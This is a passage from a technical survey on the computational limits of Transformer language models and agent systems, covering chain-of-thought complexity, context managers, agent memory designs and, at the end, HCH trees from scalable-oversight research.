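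In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate a Transformer that writes T(n) steps. The simulation takes roughly n² + T(n)² time, because each pass compares the current token with all earlier ones. The machine can also do this with memory proportional to T(n) + log n, by storing only the written text and recomputing everything else.

The table gives the resulting classes. The last column is an added calculation that assumes a constant factor of one and an output limit of 128,000 tokens.

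| Written steps for a prompt of n tokens | Problems the family can solve | Longest prompt for which the steps fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | 922,000 (the prompt limit) |
| log n | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log n | 922,000 |
| n | Everything a finite-state machine can decide, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages | 128,000 |
| n² | Includes finding out whether a directed graph has a path between two points | 357 |
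| n³ | Everything a Turing machine can decide in about n³ steps, among others | 50 |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P | Depends on the polynomial |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. There is reason to expect none, since only polynomially many chains of about log n tokens are possible. A shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is right. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Li and colleagues that chains of this length do not let a model solve problems outside TC0.

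For longer chains, a model can simulate T steps of a Turing machine with T tokens, but a Turing machine may need T² steps to simulate T tokens. The 2023 bounds therefore prove that a model gains power when the number of steps is more than squared, but they don't settle whether smaller increases help. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), even a small increase in the number of steps strictly enlarges the class of solvable problems.

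These too are theorems about scaling families. The precision has to grow with the logarithm of the total length, and the construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual architecture. It proves that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that training may not find them. For a single call, the last column of the table matters more than the names of the classes. A Turing machine does very little computation in 128,000 steps, since a laptop executes that many instructions in well under a millisecond.

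### How many steps a problem needs

Proofs that a problem needs a long chain of thought are rarer than proofs that a long chain is enough. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved several of the first kind for a simplified Transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one position. In this model, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length to compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), the middle digit of a product or the median of a list.

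The proof for parity is by contradiction. Suppose the chain is much shorter than the input. Then we can fix some of the input bits so that the attention heads read mostly those positions, whatever the other bits are. Each token of the chain now depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing those bits too determines the whole chain and the answer, but leaves a large part of the input free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer is wrong for some input.

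Chains of roughly the required length also exist. For parity, the model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. For multiplication, the schoolbook method takes about n² steps, but Amiri and colleagues use the Fourier transform to construct a chain of about n log n steps. If the chain contained only filler tokens, such as dots, it would have to be longer than any polynomial in n to solve parity.

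Tomlinson and colleagues limit the flow of information instead. In their model, wherever the input is split in two, each new token may depend only on the second part, a summary of the first part with a fixed number of bits, and a fixed number of individual tokens from the first part. If there are more possible first parts than summaries, two of them share a summary. They construct two such inputs with different correct answers for which the individually read tokens also match at every step, so the model writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong. They conclude that the chain must grow at least linearly with input length for deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding three numbers with a given sum, and finding a path in a graph.

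The majority problem shows how much these results depend on the model of a Transformer. A single threshold gate solves it, and so does one attention head that averages over all positions with logarithmic precision. With a summary of fixed size, the same problem needs a chain as long as the input, up to a constant factor. It takes experiments to determine which description fits deployed networks.

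Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on these problems at sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning switched on, it was almost perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. This fits the theory, but a model can use more tokens than it needs. With internal reasoning off and exactly 200 words of visible reasoning requested, GPT-5.2 still solved the sum and graph problems almost perfectly at the largest size. On the majority problem, it often gave a wrong total without counting the ones step by step.

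The theorems prove a linear lower bound on the number of written tokens, which would hold even if one written token were enough for every thousand input tokens. They therefore do not prove that a task needs one written token for each input token. If it did, no single call could do it for prompts of more than 128,000 tokens, although the service accepts prompts seven times as long.

### Time-bounded complexity

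Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it can be small even for a string that would take any computer too long to produce. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes time. If a program p of |p| bits prints the string s and halts after T steps, its score is |p| + log2 T, and the time-bounded complexity Kt(s) is the lowest score of any program that prints s. Doubling the running time raises the score by one, as does adding one bit to the program. Universal search reaches s in about 2^Kt(s) steps.

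To apply this to a call, let programs use F as a built-in command, and count the operations of each use. A program that contains a prompt x, passes it to F and prints the answer then gives the bound

Kt(F(x)) ≤ |x| + 2 log2|x| + log2 t + c′,

where c′ is the length of the few lines that join the parts. If the model does 10^13 operations per token, a full-length answer takes about 10^18 operations, and log2 t is about 60. An error by a factor of a thousand would change this by only ten bits. For a prompt of 100 tokens the bound is about 1,800 bits plus c′, however long the answer is.

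We already know from counting that short prompts reach few of the possible answers. The new bound lets us specify an answer that a short prompt can describe exactly but cannot elicit. Fewer than 2^10,000 programs are shorter than 10,000 bits, so at least one 10,000-bit string has a time-bounded complexity of 10,000 or more. Let s be the first such string in alphabetical order. A single sentence can ask a model for s, but if c′ is below 1,000 bits, no prompt of 500 tokens or fewer makes the model return s at temperature zero, even though s itself is only 589 tokens long. More training does not remove the problem, because it changes F and a new string then takes the place of s.

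A page of code with access to the model can find s. For each ℓ below 10,000, it runs every ℓ-bit program for 2^(10,000−ℓ) steps, then prints the first string of the right length that none of them produced. The model could write this code in a few seconds, but running it would take around 2^10,000 steps.

### Solving, writing and predicting

The same gap exists for problems that people care about. Suppose a user gives a model a 617-digit product of two large primes and asks for the factors. Trial division could take more than 10^300 attempts. Faster methods exist, but common estimates put the best published one for ordinary computers above 10^30 operations, while the call in the example can perform about 10^18. These estimates don't prove that the call must fail, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and the factors of one particular number could be stored in the weights.

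If the user asks for a program that factors numbers, about ten lines are enough:

- start with the candidate 2
- divide the number by the candidate
- if there is no remainder, print the candidate and stop
- otherwise add one to the candidate and repeat.

The model needs no information about the factors to write this program. It only has to produce code that stops at the smallest divisor, and one can prove that the code does this for all numbers at once, without running it on any of them.

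Predicting what the program will print for the 617-digit number is as hard as factoring it. In general, a model that could write a correct program for a task and predict the output of every program could solve the task without running the program. Exact prediction can also be hard when there is no problem to solve, as with a program that passes a number through a scrambling function a billion times. Some other facts about a program are easy to predict. For example, the factoring program prints 2 for any even number and eventually halts for every number above 1.

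Solving a problem can also be easier than writing a program that solves it. A model can use a terabyte of weights to judge whether a sentence sounds rude. A program that makes the same judgment without calling a model has to fit into the output limit of 272 kB, and possibly no program that small does it as well. The time limit restricts what a call can solve or predict, and the output limit restricts what it can write, so failure at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

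### The program that does the opposite

A well-known argument shows that no predictor of programs can always be right. Suppose a procedure P reads a program and outputs yes or no to predict whether the program will print 1. We can write a program D that runs P on D's own text, which D can obtain by a standard trick. D prints 0 if P outputs yes and 1 if P outputs no, so P is wrong about D either way. Turing used an argument of this form, called a diagonal argument, for the halting problem.

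The argument requires that D fit in P's input, a condition that is easy to miss when P is a language model. D has to run P, so it must either contain a description of P or have some way to call it. A trillion 8-bit weights take up 8 × 10^12 bits, while the longest prompt for GPT-6 Astra holds 15,674,000 bits. If D contained the weights, it would be about 500,000 times too long for the prompt, so the model would never have to answer a question about it and the contradiction would not arise.

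For programs that fit into a prompt and cannot call the model, the diagonal argument gives only a lower limit on the predictor's size. A predictor that is right about every program of up to n bits must itself have a description of more than about n bits, since otherwise D would be short enough to be one of those programs. With prompts of at most 15,674,000 bits, a perfect predictor has to take up about 2 MB or more. Current models are far larger than that, so this argument doesn't show that they must make mistakes. (The relevant size is that of the shortest description, so if a short program could regenerate the weights, D could contain that program instead.)

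If D may send requests to the service, however, it needs only a few lines of code and fits easily into a prompt. At temperature zero, D can send the exact prompt that the user sends and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. The model is then wrong about D, however large it is and however long it reasons within its limits. If the model samples its answers, D can still keep it from doing better than a coin flip. Suppose the model answers yes with probability p, independently each time. The prediction is right only if the user and D receive different answers, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), at most one half.

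D defeats a predictor only when the predictor must answer yes or no. A model that replies "the opposite of whatever I tell it" describes D's behaviour correctly. The argument also doesn't show how often such programs occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues more generally that theorems based on diagonal arguments need careful discussion before anyone draws practical conclusions from them.

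A version of this argument with time limits leads to the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. If P always answers within T steps, D needs only somewhat more than T steps, so P gets some questions wrong that could be settled in slightly more time. The condition about length causes no difficulty for Turing machines, because the machine stays the same while its inputs grow, and they eventually become long enough to contain its description. With a fixed prompt limit, the inputs may never become long enough.

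### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, use the time hierarchy theorem to argue that language models can neither carry out nor check tasks above a certain complexity. Based on the computation attention requires, they estimate that a model performs about N² · d operations on a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the prompt asks for. For example, they report that the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. They reason that if a task needs more steps than the model performs, the model can get it right only by accident. They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N.

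Their examples include listing all strings of k tokens, multiplying matrices, and checking whether a travelling salesman's route is the shortest possible. They say this check requires comparing about 10^17 routes for 20 cities. They infer that one agent built on a language model cannot in general verify the work of another.

The formula N² · d describes how the number of operations in attention grows, and a model of one fixed size has no growth rate. In the measured example, the model represents each token by 3,072 numbers (d), so N² · d is less than a million. The model actually performs more than 100,000 times as many operations, at 6.4 billion per token, or about two for each of its 3.2 billion weights. The hierarchy theorem is also about growth, and it proves only that some hard problems exist, not that matrix multiplication is one of them.

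Matrix multiplication falls below Sikka and Sikka's threshold. Two n × n matrices take up at least 2n² tokens, so the prompt length N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, while the schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications. The mistake is to compare n³ with N² as if n and N were about the same size. Matrix multiplication is also in TC0, so the network's depth does not rule it out in principle.

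The listing task does exceed what one call can do, but because of the output limit, not the time limit. With a two-symbol alphabet, a list of all 13-symbol strings fits in 128,000 tokens, but a list of all 14-symbol strings does not. There are n^k strings of length k over an alphabet of n symbols, and computing that number takes only a few multiplications. Sikka and Sikka's further claim that a model cannot say how many strings there are therefore doesn't follow.

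Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the time limit. They argue that each token still comes from the same basic operation and that the budget for reasoning tokens is far too small for many tasks. The first reason fails because the operations add up over the chain, and with polynomially many steps the family of Transformers can solve every problem in P. Tomlinson and colleagues account for this in their version of the argument. If every algorithm for a problem needs time T(n), and a forward pass takes time n², then the chain needs at least about T(n)/n² tokens. A problem that requires cubic time therefore needs a chain at least about as long as the input. The second reason is sound for tasks that take exponential time, where even moderate inputs would need more tokens than any service allows.

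Sikka and Sikka also give a version with specific numbers, in which the prompt tells the model to carry out more floating-point operations than it performs in responding. No single call can do this, and proving this doesn't require a hierarchy theorem. But the limit applies only to carrying out the operations, and a shorter computation may give the same result.

The claim about checking has the same weakness. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker compares all 10^17 routes, without bounds or heuristics. The standard Held-Karp algorithm, which stores the best route through each subset of cities, finds the shortest route for 20 cities in about 400 million steps. Many other tasks are much easier to check than to solve. For example, you can check the factors of a 617-digit number by multiplying them, and multiplication is in TC0.

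According to He and colleagues, a checker can verify a chain in one forward pass if each step follows from the input and a fixed number of earlier steps by a shallow computation, as each running product of rotations follows from the one before. They argue that if the model gives only its conclusion, a shallow checker would also be a shallow solver. This holds for the rotations, because a circuit can run the checker on all 60 possible answers at once, but not for factoring, which has far too many candidates.

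A call can also avoid the limit by returning a program. Multiplying two matrices takes a few lines of Python, and the interpreter's running time is not part of t. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model. Their conclusion about agents therefore holds at most for agents that do all their computing inside the network, whereas most agents that write software can also run it.

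## Proofs about repeated calls with a memory outside the model

An agent can also get past the limits of one call without running any code it has written, by making more calls and keeping text between them. What it can compute then depends on the context manager C, the code that stores text and decides what enters the window. When the network T and the decoding rule D are fixed and the temperature is zero, one choice of C leaves the system unable to reliably tell whether two long strings are equal, while another lets it carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

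### A finite window alone

Suppose the system stores nothing outside its window. Input tokens arrive from outside one at a time and go to the end of the window, as do the tokens the model writes. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out. With K tokens in the vocabulary and N places in the window, there are at most (K + 1)^N window contents, counting the filler token as one more symbol. The next content depends only on the current content and the token that arrives. The system is therefore a finite-state machine whose states are the window contents.

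Viriyasuthee states this as an equivalence, so every finite-state machine must also have a model with a finite window that simulates it. A window of two tokens is enough, with a distinct token for each state and each input symbol. The window holds the current state followed by the next input symbol, and the model writes the new state. When the next symbol arrives, the two older tokens have dropped out, and the window again holds a state and a symbol.

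This requires a Transformer that can follow any table of rules, and Cui and colleagues prove that one exists for every function from two tokens to one. It has a single layer with two attention heads, which mix the two tokens in different proportions. The layer recovers both tokens from the two mixtures and then acts as a lookup table, with a separate unit for each possible pair to select the output. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens it would need more than 17 billion numbers per token, so the proof does not offer a practical way to build a model.

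A finite-state machine that receives no new input must eventually return to an earlier state, and then it repeats itself. A model told to count upwards forever must therefore fail at some point. For GPT-6 Astra, with 1,050,000 tokens in the window and 17 bits per token, the repetition need not begin for about 2^17,850,000 steps, so this consequence of the theorem will never matter. The size of the memory matters much more, because everything the system retains from earlier text has to fit into 17,850,000 bits, or about 2.2 MB.

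### Summarising old text

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI have a command that replaces part of a long conversation with a summary. Cui and colleagues analyse a simple version of this. While the stored text fits into the window, the model continues it as usual. When it no longer fits, the manager passes its first N − 1 tokens to the model, followed by a special token that prompts it to summarise them. The model outputs one token, which replaces the N − 1 tokens in storage. With a very long input this happens repeatedly, and each time the model summarises a new stretch of input together with the summary of everything before it.

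At any moment, the stored text consists of at most N tokens that the model has already worked on and the input it has not reached. A machine that reads the input once from left to right can do the same work if it stores those tokens and has a fixed amount of space for evaluating T. The system is therefore no more powerful than a finite-state machine, however long the input is. Longer summaries don't change this as long as the manager reserves a fixed number of tokens for them.

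Such a system cannot check whether two long strings are equal. The input is a string x, a separator # and a second string, and the system should accept only if the second string is also x. Suppose a summary of 10,000 tokens has replaced all of x by the time the system has read the separator. There are more strings of 10,001 tokens than there are summaries, so two different strings x and x′ lead to the same summary. The system then gives the same answer for x#x and x′#x, and one of those answers is wrong. A similar argument shows that it cannot check whether the second string is x reversed, or whether a long binary number is the sum of two others.

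The proof requires the right answer for every pair of strings. If the system may err with a small probability, it can store far less. It could pick a random prime below 2^80, treat the first text as a number, divide it by the prime, and keep only the prime and the remainder, which together take ten tokens. It then computes the remainder for the second text and compares the two. Two different texts of a million tokens each leave the same remainder with a probability below one in 10^15, because their difference has at most 17 million prime factors. A summary of fixed length can keep the error this low for any texts that people are likely to compare, but not for texts of every length.

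The theorem also does not apply to a coding assistant that keeps files as well as summaries, because the assistant can save both strings and compare them piece by piece.

### The rotating queue

A manager can also keep the text in a queue instead of condensing it. At each step, the window holds the first N tokens, and the model writes one token. The manager adds this token to the end of the queue and deletes the token at the front. The window thus moves through the whole input and then through the model's earlier output. Schuurmans and colleagues, who proposed this scheme, acknowledge that it may seem peculiar. In training, the model learned to predict the token directly after the window, but here its output may be added a million tokens later.

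The scheme matches an older model of computation, the Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system is a finite list of rules, each of which pairs a pattern of N symbols with one or more symbols to append. At every step, the system finds the rule for the first N symbols of its string, appends that rule's symbols, and deletes the first symbol of the string. Any deterministic model with a window of N tokens can be written exactly as a Lag system with one rule for each possible window content.

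In one example, the window holds two symbols and the string is abCd, where the capital letter marks a position. The rule appends a copy of the first symbol in the window, as a capital if the second symbol is a capital and in lowercase otherwise.

| Step | String before the step | Symbols in the window | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abCd | a, b | a |
| 2 | bCda | b, C | B |
| 3 | CdaB | C, d | c |
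| 4 | daBc | d, a | d |
| 5 | aBcd | a, B | A |
| 6 | BcdA | B, c | b |
| 7 | cdAb | c, d | c |
| 8 | dAbc | d, A | D |
| 9 | AbcD | A, b | a |

The string after step 9 is bcDa. If we picture each string as a ring, the order of the letters never changes, but each pass of three steps moves the capital one place to the left. It starts at c and moves to b after three steps, a after six and d after nine, which is one place to the right of where it began.

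A Lag system can use such marks to imitate the head of a Turing machine. Each symbol in the ring represents one cell of the tape, and the symbol under the head also records the machine's current state. Moving the head to the left takes little more than two passes. Moving it to the right is harder, because each new symbol depends only on the symbol it replaces and that symbol's right-hand neighbour. Information can travel only to the left, so a signal to the right-hand neighbour has to go around the whole ring.

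The system also has to detect when the mark has arrived. Schuurmans and colleagues use three marks for this. One stays at the starting position, another circles the ring, and the third advances one place each time the circling mark completes a round. They compare the two moving marks to the second and minute hands of a clock. When the slow mark reaches the place directly to the right of the stationary one, both are in the window at once, and a rule for this pair sends a last signal around the ring to fix the head there.

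On a ring of n symbols, one move to the left takes 2n steps, and one move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With n = 1,000, a single move to the right takes 998,004,000 steps, or about 115 days at 100 tokens per second.

### Why a second token makes the difference

If the model writes one token per step and the manager deletes one, the stored string stays the same length, so a Turing machine can simulate the system with memory proportional to the length of the input. Cui and colleagues show that, conversely, such a system with a window of only two tokens can do whatever a Turing machine does in linear space. That includes comparing two strings, since both stay in the queue and the marks can visit matching positions in turn.

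But the fixed length rules out Turing-completeness. There are only K^n strings of n symbols, so a system that has not halted after K^n steps has repeated a string and will never halt. A program can therefore determine whether such a system halts on any given input, which no program can do for all Turing machines.

Users who knew how much memory a computation needed could get around this by adding enough blanks to the input. But no computable function gives a sufficient amount for every program that halts, because a computable limit on memory would give a computable limit on running time, which does not exist.

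With a second token, the system can add memory when it turns out to need some. In the construction by Schuurmans and colleagues, an end mark # follows the last cell in use. Suppose that the cells in use contain 1 and 0, and that the head has just moved past them in state q, so that the state now sits on the end mark. When the end mark reaches the front, the string is

(#, q) 1 0

and the rule for the first two symbols appends an empty cell with the state q and a new end mark:

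1 0 (empty, q) #

The step has deleted one symbol and appended two, so the string has grown from three symbols to four and the head is on a new cell. Only in this situation does the construction need to append a second symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues apply it to a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols and obtain a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Only 16 of these rules append two symbols, and without them the system could never use more memory than it started with.

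In the queue as defined, the window moves on after each forward pass produces one token, so a step cannot output two, even though a service may return answers of up to 128,000 tokens. Cui and colleagues describe a manager that solves this by calling the network twice per step with the same two symbols, first with a control token for the first output symbol and then with one for the second. The manager appends both outputs and then deletes the front of the queue. The network still writes one token at a time, and the extra power comes from how often the manager deletes.

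### A memory with named entries

The queue gives access to stored text only in a fixed order, which is why a single move can take so long. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses a memory with named entries. An entry called op holds the next prompt. In each cycle, the surrounding code fetches this prompt, fills in the contents of any other entries named in it, and calls the model. The code then searches the answer for assignments, such as an instruction to increase the entry i by one, and carries them out. The loop stops when op contains the word "halt".

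The simulation of a Turing machine stores each tape cell in a memory entry named by the cell's number. Another entry, i, holds the number of the cell under the head. Each of the machine's 15 states has a stored prompt that gives a default result and, for all but one state, a condition under which a different result applies. The code inserts the symbol under the head into the prompt, and the model has to write the result that applies. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the correct answer writes a 0, increases i to move the head right, and makes the prompt for state B the next one.

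Fourteen of the states react differently to 0 and 1, and one reacts the same way to both, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. A longer tape adds no new prompts, because the code handles the cell number before and after the call and never includes it in the prompt. A model that answers all 29 correctly at temperature zero therefore simulates the machine correctly for any number of steps. Whether an actual model does so has to be tested by experiment. Each machine step takes one call, even when the head moves to the right.

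Schuurmans restricts the surrounding code to operations that a finite-state machine can perform, such as matching simple patterns and adding one to a number digit by digit. This restriction is meant to ensure that universality doesn't follow from the code alone. But such code can already do a great deal with an unlimited memory, and Schuurmans and colleagues later identified the reliance on outside parsers as the weakness of this construction.

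### Using the window itself as the memory

A system does not need outside storage if its window is large enough. In a 2025 result that Cui and colleagues survey, Li and Wang show that a network with constant precision can simulate a Turing machine that uses s(n) cells of memory if the length of the network's window is proportional to s(n).

A simple scheme makes this plausible. The model repeatedly writes out the contents of the tape, changing only the part near the head each time. To write the next symbol, it reads the corresponding place in the previous copy, so the window must hold about one copy of the tape. Each step of the machine then takes about s(n) written tokens.

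A much shorter window would not be enough without other storage. With constant precision and a fixed number of layers, a forward pass over N tokens involves a fixed amount of data per token, so a Turing machine can carry it out in space proportional to N. Without other storage, such a model with a window of N tokens can therefore compute the same things as a Turing machine with N cells of tape, up to a constant factor in the amount of space.

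With a queue, a window of two tokens is enough because the rest of the tape is in outside storage. Li and Wang's construction keeps the whole tape in the window. In a deployed service, outside storage can grow, but the company has fixed the size of the window. Cui and colleagues therefore classify Li and Wang's result as one about a scaling family.

### Subtasks and notes

Most agents have a more structured memory than a queue. Viriyasuthee models this memory as a Quest Graph, a network of notes that each contain a goal and a response. Goals and responses come from finite sets, and the agent's next action depends only on the current note and a limited number of its neighbours. The agent can add a note, fill in a response and move to a neighbouring note, or stop. If it can return to any note and rewrite it, a row of notes can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, so the system is Turing-complete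 even though every decision uses a bounded amount of text.

Many agents work under tighter rules. They split a task into subtasks and pass only the result of each finished subtask back to the task above. In Viriyasuthee's model, the agent can add new notes only below the current one, up to a fixed number, and it cannot reopen a note once it has left it. Its memory is then a stack, because the agent always returns to the most recent unfinished task. Viriyasuthee proves that such an agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack. He includes in this class ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Agents that first list several subtasks and choose among them later, as in the search method Tree of Thoughts, are equivalent to nondeterministic pushdown automata.

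A system with a stack can check whether one string is the reverse of another by putting the symbols of the first string on the stack, then removing one to compare with each symbol of the second. This method fails for checking whether two strings are equal, because the symbol needed first is at the bottom of the stack. The arrangements differ on these two tests as follows, where "yes" means that some system of that kind passes the test for strings of every length.

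| What surrounds the model | Resulting power | Is the second string the reverse of the first? | Are the two strings equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the window | Finite-state machine | No | No |
| Summaries of old text | Finite-state machine at most | No | No |
| Subtasks on a stack | Pushdown automaton | Yes | No |
| Queue, one token per step | Turing machine with linear space | Yes | Yes |
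| Queue, sometimes two tokens per step | Turing machine | Yes | Yes |
| Named entries that the system can rewrite | Turing machine | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the agent can revisit and rewrite | Turing machine | Yes | Yes |

Letting an agent search its old notes does not necessarily make it more powerful. In ordinary retrieval, the query comes from a bounded context, so only finitely many queries exist. Viriyasuthee argues that a finite set of addresses adds nothing to the power of a stack, because a single response could list what every address currently holds. In the stronger version, each new note gets a tag computed from the previous note's tag, such as a number one higher, and a search returns the latest note with the matching tag. The agent can then keep the tape to the left of the head on its stack and fetch the part to the right by number. This makes the system Turing-complete without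 changing any old note, which is useful for keeping a record of what the agent did.

Access to old results also saves time on tasks that a stack can handle. Suppose each of N tasks needs the results of all the earlier ones. With tagged retrieval, the agent computes each result once and then looks it up, which takes about N² log N operations. With only a stack, it has to recompute shared results each time it needs them, which takes at least 2^(N−1) operations. For 30 tasks, this is about 537 million operations, although the tasks have only 435 dependencies between them. The comparison assumes responses have a fixed size. If a subtask could return all earlier results along with its own, the agent wouldn't have to repeat the work.

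### Which sequences of actions are possible

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a similar hierarchy by a different route. It describes an agent by its traces. A trace is a sequence of pairs, each an input the agent received and the action it took in reply. Because models sample and tools can behave unpredictably, every trace has a probability, and the theorems concern the set of traces with probability above zero. If the agent's controller has a bounded memory, a finite-state machine can recognise this set. If its memory is a strict stack of calls, a pushdown automaton can. For a controller with unlimited read-write memory, the theorems guarantee only that a Turing machine can list the possible traces.

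The proof for bounded memory groups the agent's detailed configurations into finitely many abstract states, such that configurations in the same state allow the same next moves. An arrow goes from one abstract state to another wherever a step is possible, labeled with the input and the action. The resulting diagram is a finite-state machine, and the possible traces are exactly the sequences of labels along its arrows.

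Viriyasuthee's hierarchy describes what a system can compute at temperature zero, while the similar hierarchy from Koohestani and colleagues allows sampling and describes what an agent might do. If an agent compares two strings correctly in 99% of runs, its possible traces include both right and wrong answers, so the set of traces does not show how often it answers correctly.

They also draw the boundary of the agent in different places. In a Quest Graph, the notes are the only working memory. Koohestani and colleagues limit what the controller carries from one step to the next but not the power of its tools. If a disk counts as part of the environment, an agent that saves its notes there could therefore have a finite-state controller by their definition, even though the agent and the disk together are Turing-complete. Their definition also requires a finite set of actions, so they have to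 sort free text, such as a search query, into finitely many categories.

Their approach is useful for checking safety. For a finite set of abstract states with known transition probabilities, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state can be found by solving a system of linear equations. No general method can do this for a controller with unlimited read-write memory, since it would have to solve the halting problem. Koohestani and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the weakest type of memory adequate for the task. But Viriyasuthee's calculation shows that an agent limited to a stack may need exponentially more work. Even with bounded memory, the check is feasible only with a small number of abstract states that still separate safe behaviour from unsafe, because nobody can enumerate the 2^17,850,000 possible contents of a window.

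### How much of the credit belongs to the model

Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects the power of a deployed system more than the Transformer does, but Lewandowski and colleagues describe universal computation as intrinsic to how language models produce text. One way to compare these views is to replace the model with something trivial and check whether the system is still universal.

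A manager that can run any Python program can ignore the model altogether and do all the computation itself. Access to an interpreter therefore doesn't show that a model is universal. For this reason, Cui and colleagues restrict the managers they analyse to a queue, a fixed number of extra memory cells and simple operations such as deleting the front token. An agent is no less capable when its manager does the computation, since a user who needs a result has no reason to care which part computed it.

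The memory with named entries also fails this test, even though its code is restricted. Suppose we store each correct result under a name made up of the state and the symbol, such as A0 for state A reading a 0. The prompt for state A then only needs an instruction to insert the entry whose name is A followed by the symbol under the head. The code finds the right result before the call, and the model only has to repeat its prompt. This takes three nested insertions where Schuurmans uses two, but the number is still fixed, so the code stays within the finite-state limit. The construction proves that a model can serve as the processor of a universal computer, but the same code and memory would still be universal if a function that returns its input unchanged replaced the model.

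The queue construction depends more on the model. If the model copied the first symbol in its window, the string would just rotate forever. The model has to apply the rules, and the manager contributes only the order in which it reads and writes. However, a table with 2,027 entries could also apply the rules, so universality doesn't require any of the abilities people usually value in a language model. It is more notable that a prompt might get an existing model to follow such a table without further training. The proofs assume this is possible, and experiments have to show that it is.

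The upper limits in these theorems hold for every model, whatever its training. A system with only summaries cannot compare strings of unlimited length without error, no matter how good the network is. The positive results show only that a suitable model exists, or that a given model would be sufficient if it always followed certain rules. Cui and colleagues are therefore right to stress the manager when discussing which class a system can reach. But the theorems give no reason to think that the manager matters more than the model for how well the system does ordinary tasks within that class.

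Cui and colleagues credit much of their motivation to a 2024 blog post by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, which argues informally that many claims of Turing-completeness for Transformers have hidden problems. They say the usual problem is that the model changes as the input grows. This criticism applies to Li and Wang's result, though that result still establishes how much window a computation needs. With the queue and the named entries, the network stays the same and only the stored text grows, so the criticism does not apply.

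A model with a real disk is as finite as a laptop, so it is still a finite-state machine. But the simulation by Schuurmans and colleagues never requires infinite memory at any moment, because it adds a cell only when the head reaches the end of the tape. The theorem therefore means that the procedure itself sets no limit on memory and can keep adding cells until the storage is full.

The differences between managers also remain on a finite machine. With a one-terabyte disk, a system that relies on summaries carries forward at most the 2.2 MB in its window, whereas a system with named entries can use the whole disk. But a single loop would run out of time long before it filled that disk.

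## Proofs about trees of calls, from work on supervising AI

Calls can run in one long loop, with a queue or a set of named entries as memory. They can also form a tree, in which a call hands parts of its question to further calls, waits for the answers and combines them. Much of the theory of such trees comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. The respondents in these trees are usually people with little time, but the proofs only require that each respondent does a limited amount of work on a limited amount of text. The proofs therefore also apply to trees of calls to a language model, like those in the recursive language models that developers have since built.

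### Humans consulting HCH

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a process called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who may consult further copies.

In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of such schemes, each person has 15 minutes. Someone computing 351 × 5019 could ask for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019 and add the results. To keep the tree finite, each call has a budget of further calls, which it divides among its sub-questions. A six-level tree in which every call above the lowest level asked ten sub-questions would contain 111,111 calls and nearly 28,000 hours of work, but nobody would read more than ten answers.

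If the clock keeps running while human respondents wait for answers, the whole tree has to finish within the 15 minutes given to the person at the top. Ought prefers to stop the clock and let another worker continue from the written record, which loses anything the first worker had in mind but did not write down. A language model loses nothing this way, because its next token depends only on the text in the window.

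The definition of HCH determines an answer only if the sub-questions eventually end. For example, if the person passes a question on unchanged, the definition requires only that the machine's answer equal itself, which is true of any answer.

HCH has two versions. In weak HCH, messages are plain text whose length is at most polynomial in that of the original question. In strong HCH, messages may also contain pointers, short names for texts or conversations stored elsewhere. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which is too long to show to one person. With pointers, the person sees the first few elements and a pointer to the rest, which they can open or pass on unopened. A pointer can also stand for a conversation with another copy at a certain moment, and anyone who has the pointer can send that copy a follow-up question.

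### From a chain of questions to a tree

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, uses HCH to compare proposals for training AI. Suppose developers train a model M to imitate H, a person who can ask M questions while answering. If training succeeds perfectly, then M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q, which is the equation that defines HCH. Hubinger assumes that H can perform any polynomial-time computation and sets no limit on M.

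A training proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every optimal M solve the problem. The definition doesn't require H to be able to check M's answers.

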